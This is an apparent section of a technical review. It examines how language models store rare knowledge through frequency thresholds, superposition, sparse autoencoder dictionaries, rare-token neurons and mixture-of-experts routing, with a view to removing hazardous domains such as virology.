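One way to help a model learn from a small dataset is to discard some of its facts. In the runs above, keeping only 720,000 biographies raised recall over the full set from near zero to 40%, even though the model never saw the other 560,000. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, this lowered the average score on five general tests by 1.1 percentage points. Raising the ratio to 0.3 without discarding any biographies lowered the score by 2.1 points and did not improve recall.

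The other remedy is to state each fact in fewer tokens, which reduces *s* in the formula. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mix in which 10% of the text came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about 275,000 real people and ten paraphrases of each. They then added short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the biographical material at 10% of the mix. Adding short lines equal to 10% of the biographical dataset's length roughly doubled how often each fact appeared and quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often as it did without the short lines, and the model learned 20 times as many birth dates.

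Both remedies imply that the same body of knowledge can fall above or below the threshold, depending on how the corpus presents it. By the same logic, removing nine tenths of the documents that state a hazardous fact could keep a model from learning it. Removing other hazardous facts would not, because it wouldn't change how often the first fact appeared.

### When surrounding text slows learning

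Other text can interfere with rare facts in ways besides competing for capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment with useful biographies as one eighth of the tokens. The other seven eighths were filler biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that the model learned almost nothing about any of them.

After 100 exposures to each useful biography, capacity for useful facts was about 0.05 bits per parameter, 20 times lower than without filler. Capacity rose to about 0.33 bits after 300 exposures, 0.67 after 600 and 0.77 after 1,000, still well below the 2 bits that models reached after 1,000 exposures without filler.

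The knapsack argument can't explain this loss. With 200,000 useful people, each one appeared about 70 times as often as each person in the filler, so the best learner would have stored the facts about all the useful people before using any capacity on the others. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning.

Two variations support their reading. Filler that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. With the original filler, putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker worked like a web address that identifies a reliable site. It didn't make the facts more frequent or the model larger, so its benefit must come from making the facts easier to learn.

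Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, describe a mechanism that could connect slow learning with limited capacity. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks, some common and some rare. Each task depended on several *features*, or properties of the input. In their analysis, the best network with room for *n* features keeps the *n* with the highest product of task frequency and feature strength. This is the same as the knapsack rule, except that capacity is measured in dimensions instead of bits.

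What a network learns first affects how well it can learn the rest. Common tasks produce large gradients until the network has learned them. A small network never finishes learning them, so their updates keep overwriting what it learns about a rare task. A larger network has room for nearly all the common features. Once it has learned them, their gradients shrink, and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

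Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task, sometimes for 1,280 steps or more, and then presented it in a concentrated batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks learned some of the task from each batch and forgot it before the next. Larger networks retained more and improved over time. The researchers then pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on an ordinary text corpus with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and gradients from different tasks interfered less in these models.

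This mechanism could also explain the difference between the two kinds of filler. A model quickly learns repeated facts about 1,000 people, and the text then produces only small gradients, whereas facts about 100 million people keep producing gradients that the model can't use.

Ordinary text doesn't always slow the learning of facts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that mixing pretraining data into later training helped models learn new facts, but doesn't establish why. The data may have restored abilities that the later training had damaged, or made the weights easier to change.

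### From biographies to hazardous domains

Most of these experiments used mixing ratios of 10% or more, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter flagged less than 1% of web documents as hazardous biology. But the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so the difference in share is not decisive by itself. A domain with a 0.1% share might still repeat its central findings thousands of times.

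Frontier models are also far larger. In the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was about three exposures per billion tokens. If the threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about one exposure per trillion tokens. However, size may have a smaller effect than that. The 410-million-parameter model's threshold was only three or four times lower than the 70-million-parameter model's, while the theory predicts about ten times lower. Extrapolating from the observed difference gives 10 to 50 exposures per trillion tokens. For a run of 6 trillion tokens, the two estimates span 6 to 300 exposures, and both assume that trends in small models continue over a thousandfold increase in size.

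Real domains probably don't have one sharp threshold. All the biographies in the main experiments were equally common and hard, so the model crossed the threshold for all of them at about the same mixing ratio. Gu and colleagues note that a mixed source such as Wikipedia contains knowledge of varying difficulty, which would make the transition more gradual. Under the theory, a growing model would learn a domain's most frequent facts first and then progressively rarer ones.

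Such a blurred transition may be why model size can seem to matter little for choosing a data mixture when mixtures are judged by average loss. *Domain2Vec* (2025) compared mixtures of web text and a collection of knowledge-rich text for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On each validation set, the mixtures ranked in nearly the same order at both sizes. This is consistent with the threshold experiments, because average loss can hide poor recall of rare facts.

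The invented biographies also had nothing in common with the web text, as the theorem assumes, but virology overlaps heavily with the rest of biology. A bit that helps predict both kinds of text lowers the loss on both, so it can be worth storing even if virology is extremely rare. Only knowledge specific to virology has to appear often enough on its own to be worth storing. This fits Roland and colleagues' suspicion that the domain-specific part of what a model learns grows with the model's size.

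It is also uncertain whether capacity is the main limit in large models. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) tests this in models that memorize which web page answers a query. With exposures per page held constant, larger models learned more from each exposure, but the number of pages made almost no difference. If the models had been running out of capacity, they should have learned less about each page as the number of pages grew. Within the range tested, the evidence suggests that learning was limited by too few exposures rather than too little capacity.

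The knapsack account also measures capacity in bits, so it does not show whether a model stores virology in neurons used only for virology or through small changes to weights used for every subject.

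## How rare features share dimensions with common ones

How a network's bits are divided between datasets determines how much it stores about a rare domain, but not where it stores that information. Superposition theory addresses the location more directly because it measures capacity in dimensions.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The model usually represents a *feature*, or property, of the input as a direction in this space. One direction might stand for French text and another for a mention of a virus. At most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another, and there are probably far more features worth representing. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes *interference*, which means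 that when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions seem slightly present too.

### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in small networks that compress a list of made-up features and then try to reconstruct it. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns a list *x* of *n* features into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, then back into a list *x*′ of *n* numbers:

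*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction for feature *i*. Training minimizes the average of

Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

where *I*ᵢ is the *importance* of feature *i*, or how much an error on it counts. In a language model, we can think of importance as how much a feature helps to predict the next token when it is present. How often the feature is present is a separate quantity.

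One network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

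To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its *feature dimensionality*:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature *i*, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including *i* itself, extend along the direction of *Ŵ*ᵢ.

| Outcome for a feature | Its direction | *D* |
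|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | At right angles to all others | 1 |
| Shared dimension | Opposite to one other feature | 1/2 |
| Shared dimensions | One of five in a pentagon | 2/5 |
| Dropped | Length zero | 0 |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these values can't add up to more than *m*. The pentagon reaches this limit, since its five values of 2/5 add up to 2. Once a layer reaches this limit, a rare feature can gain room only if other features lose some.

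### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows what determines the outcome. Suppose feature 1 is common, feature 2 is rare, and the network has one dimension for both. To keep the arithmetic simple, we allow only weights of −1, 0 and 1 and set the offsets to zero.

If the common feature gets the dimension, the network reconstructs it perfectly and always reads the rare feature as zero. The error on the rare feature is then its full value. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is

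*I*₂ · P(2) / 3

where P(2) is the probability that the rare feature is present.

The network can also place the two features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* then signals the common feature and a negative *h* the rare one. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the false negative reading of the other, and the reconstruction is perfect. When both are present, they partly cancel, and both reconstructions are too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers is 1/6, so the expected loss is

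(*I*₁ + *I*₂) · P(both) / 6

Sharing is better than dropping the rare feature when

P(1 given 2) < 2*I*₂ / (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

The left side is the probability that the common feature is present when the rare one is. The rare feature's frequency cancels out because both losses arise only when that feature is present. If the feature were ten times rarer, both losses would be ten times smaller and the choice would be the same.

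The table is for a common feature present in 10% of tokens and a rare one present in 0.01%. The losses are in millionths, with *I*₁ = 1.

| Importance of rare feature | P(1 given 2) | Loss if dropped | Loss if shared | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33.3 | 3.3 | Share |
| 1 | 90% | 33.3 | 30.0 | Share |
| 0.25 | 10% | 8.3 | 2.1 | Share |
| 0.25 | 90% | 8.3 | 18.8 | Drop |

The network could instead give the dimension to the rare feature and drop the common one, for a loss of *I*₁ · P(1) / 3. This loss is lower than that of dropping the rare feature only if the rare feature's frequency times its importance exceeds the common feature's. With these frequencies, the rare feature would have to be more than 1,000 times as important. For the loss to be lower than that of sharing as well, the rare feature would have to be about 2,000 times as important if it never appears without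 the common feature, and about 20,000 times if the two are independent. A rare feature is therefore unlikely to take a dimension away from a common one. It will usually share the dimension or be dropped, depending mainly on how often the two appear together.

The exact threshold depends on the features' values. Shi and colleagues analyze a version with equally important, independent features that are either 0 or 1. In that version, features that appear together cancel completely, and sharing is better only if each feature is present less than half the time.

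### Finding and removing a feature that shares a dimension

Sharing dimensions can make a rare feature hard to find. Researchers often use a *linear probe* to look for features, which predicts a feature's value as a weighted sum of the network's activations. In Shi and colleagues' example, the best linear probe explains only half of the variance in each of the two features, however rare they are. A readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it when both features are rare.

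The gap between a linear probe and the ReLU readout is wider when the features differ in frequency. If the features are independent and present in 10% and 0.01% of tokens, almost all the variation in *h* comes from the common one. The linear probe would explain about 0.1% of the variance in the rare feature, while the ReLU readout would explain about 90%. A low linear probe score therefore doesn't show that the network has dropped the feature.

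Setting *h* to zero erases both the rare feature and the common one, so by the ablation test the dimension is shared capacity. But setting only the negative values of *h* to zero would erase the rare feature and leave the reconstruction of the common one unchanged, because the two features have opposite signs. This wouldn't work on a pentagon, where several features contribute to the same values.

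### When rarity itself matters

With more features, a network can drop one just because it is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was present 5% of the time, the best arrangement was a pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it and took up some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite features, without the rare one.

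This is compatible with the two-feature result because the interference differs. In an opposite pair, interference does harm only when both features are present. In a pentagon, neighbouring features point partly the same way, so one feature on its own produces weak false readings of its neighbours. The network can suppress these with a negative offset, but this also weakens correct readings. Readings of the common features are therefore less accurate whether or not the rare one is present, while the benefit of keeping the rare feature shrinks as it becomes rarer.

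Chance may also affect how features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient updates could not easily move a network from one arrangement of features to another, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result, which developers of large models can rarely do.

### Which features share with which

In other experiments, the researchers controlled which features appeared together. Features that never appeared together tended to end up in opposite directions. Features that always appeared together tended to end up at right angles, or side by side if there was too little room. With even less room, the network merged them into a single feature.

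A larger network had ten dimensions to represent two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. The network represented features from the same set at nearly right angles to each other, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets.

If language models behave similarly, virology features should be fairly distinct from one another, because they often appear in the same texts. They should overlap more with features from subjects that rarely appear alongside virology, such as football.

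Two subjects can share capacity by using the same features or by using different features whose directions overlap, which is called superposition. Virology and cell biology, for example, may both use the same feature for proteins. Removing that feature would harm both subjects, even if it has a dimension to itself, which is why removing virology would be expected to do most damage to related subjects. Damage to cell biology after an ablation would therefore suggest common features. Virology and football are more likely to share capacity through overlapping directions, so damage to football would suggest superposition.

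### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a similar model in which all features were equally important but some were much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with *weight decay*, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and with a reversed version that pushed every feature's vector towards length 1.

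In *weak superposition*, the network represents only the most frequent features, roughly as many as it has dimensions, and the loss depends on how often the remaining features appear. In *strong superposition*, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps.

In strong superposition, the vectors for the most frequent features were slightly longer than 1, and those for rarer features were slightly shorter than 1. With *m* dimensions, the first group had about *m*²/2 features, which can be far more than *m*. For example, with 10 dimensions and 1,000 features, about 50 would be in the first group and 950 in the second.

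Frequent and rare features differed more in their overlaps than in their lengths. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the average squared overlap between them can't be much below 1/*m*. The frequent features came close to this minimum. Rare features had larger overlaps, and in some runs their average squared overlap was near 1, so they pointed in almost the same or opposite directions.

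Liu and colleagues propose that the network puts rare features in a narrow region, where they interfere with one another but hardly with frequent features. If so, a rare feature shares its dimensions mainly with other rare features. Removing a rare domain might then slightly reduce performance on ordinary text but greatly reduce it on other rare domains, which a test on average web text would not detect. Liu and colleagues caution that dividing features into rare and frequent is too simple, and that the space a feature gets may shrink gradually as the feature becomes rarer.

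### Evidence from language models

To compare their model with real ones, Liu and colleagues examined language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied each model's final matrix, which has one row per token and turns the last layer's output into scores for the possible next tokens. The vocabularies contain around 50,000 tokens or more, far more than the number of dimensions.

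All the rows had lengths well above zero, and the average squared overlap between them fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the model width *m* increased. The part of the loss that depends on width fell in proportion to 1/*m*^0.91, close to the 1/*m* that the toy model predicts for strong superposition. The researchers conclude from this that language models are in the strong regime.

There is good evidence that tokens share dimensions, which is hard to avoid with so many tokens, but much weaker evidence on whether the models represent rare tokens well. Every token has a row in the matrix from the start of training. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model benefits from giving an unimportant token a non-zero row, because the row can point away from the other tokens, which keeps the token's score low. A long row could therefore help the model avoid a rare token rather than use it. Shi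 and colleagues add that the measurements describe the final matrix and don't establish what causes the loss to fall across the whole network.

The 1/*m* figure still gives a rough estimate of the damage from overlap. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, removing one direction would remove about 0.02% of the squared length of a typical other feature, and removing 400 dimensions' worth of virology features would remove about 10%. This estimate assumes that the other features point in random directions relative to virology, but it shows that even small overlaps add up when a domain has many features.

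### Why rare concepts are missing from feature dictionaries

Language models, unlike toy models, don't come with a list of their features, so researchers often estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs the model's activations at each token as a weighted sum of a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

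They then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had an entry. For each word, they took the five entries that responded most strongly, had Sonnet describe what each one responded to, and asked a person whether any description specifically matched the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching a sample of similar text for its name.

Common concepts almost always had an entry, and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Only entries that sometimes respond are useful, and in the largest dictionary about 12 million of the 34 million were active, meaning they responded at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of active entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens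 needs a dictionary with about a billion active entries for an even chance.

The sparse autoencoder may account for part of this pattern. Like the model it describes, it has limited capacity and is trained to minimize an average over tokens, which gives rare concepts little weight. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so they could not tell how much of the pattern came from the model and how much from the autoencoder.

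A missing entry therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the feature. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent a concept by combining several features. In their example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The dictionaries were guaranteed to capture only 65% of the variance in the activations, so much of what the model represents may be in the rest.

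The gap could be very wide for a rare domain. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a concept could appear nearly 500,000 times and have only about an even chance of an entry among 12 million. The extrapolation from invented biographies to a 405-billion-parameter model gave at most a few hundred exposures per fact. The two estimates come from different models and count different things, but they suggest that a model could learn many facts about a virus that has no entry of its own.

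Finding a dictionary entry for a concept doesn't show that the concept has its own dimension. Each entry is a direction, and a dictionary with 12 million entries has far more entries than the layer has dimensions, so most must overlap with others. The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

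### From directions to neurons and weights

A feature with its own dimension doesn't necessarily have its own neuron. Suppose two neurons each carry one feature. If we rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Ablating either neuron would then damage both features, while removing one direction would damage only one. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the entries they sampled from the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

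A neuron that responds to several features does not show that the network ran out of room. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random starting weights caused features to share a neuron, even though there was enough room to separate them all.

The toy models also simplify the features. Many of the theoretical results assume that features occur independently, but the features of a subject such as virology tend to appear together. In models by Prieto and colleagues (2026), correlated features sometimes helped to reconstruct one another, so overlap was not purely harmful. Some concepts in language models also seem to take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, so it isn't always clear what having their own dimension would mean.

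A more serious limitation is that the basic toy model has a single narrow layer and only has to preserve its inputs. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, to recall where someone was born, it has to combine the person's name with the question about a birthplace. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that this kind of computation needs far more dimensions than storage does. A layer with *m* dimensions can represent a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with *m*. But if a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen list of combinations of two features, the list can contain at most about *m*²/log *m* combinations.

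A layer has about *m*² weights, so the limit comes from the number of weights rather than the number of directions. This fits the finding that models store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. It also suggests that a network will probably run short of weights for rare facts before it runs short of directions, although the proof covers whole families of tasks and not any one network.

It is also unclear whether training leads features to share neurons when the network has to compute something. In an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), described in the survey, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. When errors were raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each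 neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models use neither of these losses, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement they will learn.

Even a complete map of the directions would not show which weights a developer has to change. Two virology facts could depend on separate neurons that write to overlapping directions, or on the same neurons writing to orthogonal directions. Ablating those neurons or editing their weights would have different effects in the two cases.

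## Whether rare words get their own neurons or experts

A direct way to look for dedicated neurons is to ablate neurons one at a time and measure the loss on rare words. Jing Liu and co-authors did this in three papers: *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). They studied models from the older GPT-2 and Pythia families and looked only at the last layer's MLP, whose output feeds almost directly into the next-token scores.

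### Ranking neurons by their effect on rare tokens

The papers use *mean ablation*, which fixes a neuron at its average value instead of at zero. This removes what the neuron signals about a particular text but keeps its constant contribution. If neuron *i* has the value *n*ᵢ, an average of *n̄*ᵢ and output weights *w*ᵢ, the network's final list of numbers *x* becomes

*x̃* = *x* + (*n̄*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

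The neuron's influence is the average absolute change in loss over the test tokens. Because the change is absolute, a neuron that makes rare tokens less likely can rank as high as one that makes them more likely.

*Distributed Specialization* tested on 25,088 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. It dropped the rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and counted the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and those above it as common.

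They then ranked the neurons from most to least influential. For common tokens, influence followed a power law:

influence ∝ 1 / rank^*κ*

*No Clustering, No Routing* ranks neurons by influence and reports a power-law exponent of *κ* = 1.84. Under that power law, the neuron ranked 20th would have about 28% of the influence of the neuron ranked 10th. For rare tokens, the top 1% or so of neurons formed a "plateau" with more influence than the power law predicts, the next group followed it, and the influence of the large remainder fell off much faster. In Pythia-410M, the plateau contained 1.7% of neurons and the remainder 87%.

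The name "plateau" is slightly misleading, because *Emergent Specialization* reports that influence falls with rank about as steeply there as in the middle group, but from a higher level. The plateau was missing early in training and grew as training went on.

The size of the plateau depends on the study. *No Clustering, No Routing* puts only the top 15 to 20 neurons in it, less than 0.5% of the layer. The definition of a rare token also varies, since the two other papers set the cut at the 50th percentile. A plateau appeared under both definitions, which is reassuring, but there is no agreed list of rare-token neurons.

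### Specialized but scattered

The researchers wanted to know whether these neurons form a separate module, with its own connections to the rest of the network, or are spread through the layer and work together.

They first measured how far the neurons vary together. The *effective dimensionality* of a group is the number of independent patterns needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations, as a fraction of the number of neurons. In Pythia 2.8B, it would take about 72 patterns to account for that much variance in 100 plateau neurons, and about 89 in 100 random neurons.

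*Distributed Specialization* also connected plateau neurons that tend to be active together and used an algorithm to group them into communities. *Modularity* measures how much stronger the connections within communities are than expected by chance. The table gives both results.

| Model | Effective dimensionality, plateau | Random | Modularity, plateau | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
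| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Finally, they switched off attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. If rare tokens had their own route to the plateau neurons, removing one important head should have a large effect. In the largest GPT-2 model, removing the most important head lowered plateau activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 45%. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

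The papers conclude that the neurons for rare words are specialized and coordinated, but that they are scattered through the layer and receive input through the same attention heads as other neurons.

The evidence on attention supports this fairly well, but the evidence against modules is weaker. Modularity was higher for plateau neurons than for random ones in all five models, though the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B. *No Clustering, No Routing* measured connections differently and found no difference between plateau and random neurons. The test included only plateau neurons, so it measures whether they split into subgroups. If they all belonged to one tight module, the test could find no subgroups, just as it would if there were no module.

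The coordination may also be weak. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of plateau neurons, against 0.03 for random ones, but the correlations in its appendix are between 0.004 and 0.052. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's average, so neurons that are usually somewhat active can have a high cosine similarity without varying together. This might explain part of the gap.

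Someone who wants to remove a domain needs to ablate its neurons without harming the model's performance on other text. It matters little whether those neurons are scattered, because a program can ablate scattered neurons as easily as adjacent ones.

### Influence on rare tokens is not specificity

None of the three papers establishes that rare tokens get their own neurons. They compare the shape of the neuron ranking for rare tokens with its shape for common tokens, but the same neuron could be near the top of both rankings. Liu writes that plateau neurons are largely inactive on common tokens, but doesn't report the loss on common tokens after ablating them. The researchers also ablated neurons one at a time, which can miss knowledge stored redundantly in several neurons.

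The loss on rare tokens is also more sensitive to any disturbance. If a neuron raises the score of the correct token by a small amount *δ*, the loss falls by about (1 − *p*)*δ*, where *p* is the probability the token already had. The loss therefore falls by 0.1*δ* for a token at 90% and 0.99*δ* for one at 1%. This would raise the influence of all neurons that affect rare tokens, so it doesn't explain the plateau by itself. But it means a large effect on rare tokens is weak evidence of specialization.

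A plateau neuron might only adjust how likely rare tokens are in general. The ablation method comes from Stolfo and colleagues (2024), who found neurons that shift token scores according to token frequency. Ablating such a neuron would affect virus names, surnames and misspellings alike. The papers don't test whether different plateau neurons serve different subjects.

Token rarity is a poor measure of domain rarity, since most tokens in a virology paper are common. The last layer may also be the wrong place to look, because a model could recall a fact about a virus in earlier layers and use the last one mainly to adjust the output probabilities. The largest model in these studies had 2.8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the pattern holds in current models.

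### Experts chosen by a router

GPT-2 and Pythia use every neuron for every token. A mixture-of-experts model seems better suited to giving a rare domain its own capacity, because a *router* in each layer selects the few MLPs, or *experts*, that process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

The router, which receives no subject label, multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and confirms this in five models. Virology tokens could share an expert if their vectors were similar to one another and different from those of other text.

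There is good evidence that routing depends partly on subject. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that texts on biology, cooking, sports and programming form separate clusters when grouped by the experts they use. *Ban&Pick* (2025) found that some experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are used up to six times as often as average, and that in most layers these experts differ between mathematics, code and general text. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) identified an expert that medical images preferentially activate. But an expert used often for medical text may also be used for other subjects.

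In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that experts normally cover many unrelated topics. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted its use and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The average was 11.3, so each expert's features were more related than chance but still covered many unrelated topics.

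They also ran text from 16 sources, including legal, scientific and code collections, through the model. For each expert and source they calculated

(share of the expert's tokens from the source) / (share of all tokens from the source)

A ratio of 1 means the source's share of the expert's tokens matches its share of the corpus. Most ratios were close to 1 or below it, though a few experts had much higher ratios for sources such as GitHub. Dividing by corpus share is useful for rare domains, since a small domain could supply few of an expert's tokens and still have its tokens sent to that expert unusually often. However, Lasy and colleagues don't compare the ratios of small and large sources.

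### Specialization inside experts

Subject specialization is clearer among neurons than among whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to the layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between samples from the same domain and by 15–24% between samples from different domains. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

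On average, 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were in no other group's top set, and the rest were shared. The proportion specific to a subject is probably higher, because some groups contained the same subject in another format. Most of a domain's exclusive neurons were in 13–23% of the experts, but these experts also contained neurons for other domains.

Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same subject or language, the top sets for multiple-choice questions and for tasks that required longer answers overlapped by only 35%. A researcher who looks for virology neurons with a multiple-choice test may therefore find many neurons for answering multiple-choice questions and miss some that the model uses to write about viruses.

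The top neurons affect performance. Zhou and colleagues removed half the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, choosing them by importance across 11 domains, and the model scored 4% on a programming test. When they chose the same number by importance across five text-generation domains, it scored 67%. But this experiment doesn't test whether removing the neurons for one subject leaves the rest intact.

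### Do common subjects get more experts?

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, come closest to relating specialization to frequency. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then calculated how much each expert contributed to each of the autoencoder's entries, of which there were about a million. For more than half the entries, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the activation.

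A language model then labelled each expert from descriptions of these entries and grouped the labels into domains. Of the 128 experts, 28 were in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning. Java was the subject of 87% of one expert's sampled entries, compared with 2% for the other experts. Art appeared in only one label, for an expert that also covered animals.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that subjects with more training text get more experts. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture because Qwen's data mixture is secret. They point to Llama 3, whose published mixture was about 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning. Qwen had more experts for computing than for mathematics, even though Llama 3's mixture had less code than mathematics and reasoning, but the two models may have had quite different training data.

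The labels would also tend to hide a rare domain. An expert in this layer dominated about 9,000 entries on average, and its label came from a sample of at most 2,000. If 100 of the 9,000 entries concerned virology, about 22 would be in the sample, too few to affect a label based on the most frequent words. Virology could therefore have its own neurons inside an expert even if the list included no virology expert.

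### Load balancing and small domains

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. Developers therefore use *load balancing*, often a penalty added to the loss, to spread tokens evenly. This discourages the router from reserving an expert for a small domain.

With perfect load balance, each expert processes a fraction *k*/*E* of all tokens, where *k* is the number of experts used per token and *E* is the number in the layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is 8/128, or 6.25%. A domain would therefore need at least 6.25% of the tokens to fill one expert, even if all its tokens used that expert. A domain with a 0.94% share, the fraction of web documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter flagged as hazardous biology, would fill at most 15% of an expert, and the rest of that expert's tokens would have to come from other domains.

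Real models are not perfectly balanced, so an expert could be underused. Using more, smaller experts would also lower the minimum if each token still used the same number of them. Load balancing applies to whole experts, so virology could still have its own neurons inside an expert that also handles cooking. Lasy and colleagues expect experts to combine unrelated subjects like these, because subjects that rarely appear together interfere less, as in superposition.

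It also matters how much text developers balance the load over. If a small batch comes mostly from one virology paper, the penalty pushes the router to spread that paper over all the experts. Wang and colleagues write each token's list as *h*ᵢ = *μ* + *ξ*ᵢ, where *μ* is what the batch's tokens have in common and *ξ*ᵢ is what distinguishes token *i*. They prove, for a simplified penalty and small router scores, that near-perfect balance requires *μ* to add almost the same amount to every expert's score, so that it has no effect on which experts the router chooses. In a batch of virology text, *μ* would include the subject itself, so the router would learn to choose experts without using the subject.

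In a large mixed batch, virology helps distinguish tokens, so the router can still use it. Wang and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose finding fits this explanation: models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic. Wang and colleagues did not train models to test their explanation. Two models that balance the load without a penalty showed no sign that the router was suppressing the shared direction, so the effect probably depends on the training method. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* uses domain labels to make routing differ more between domains.

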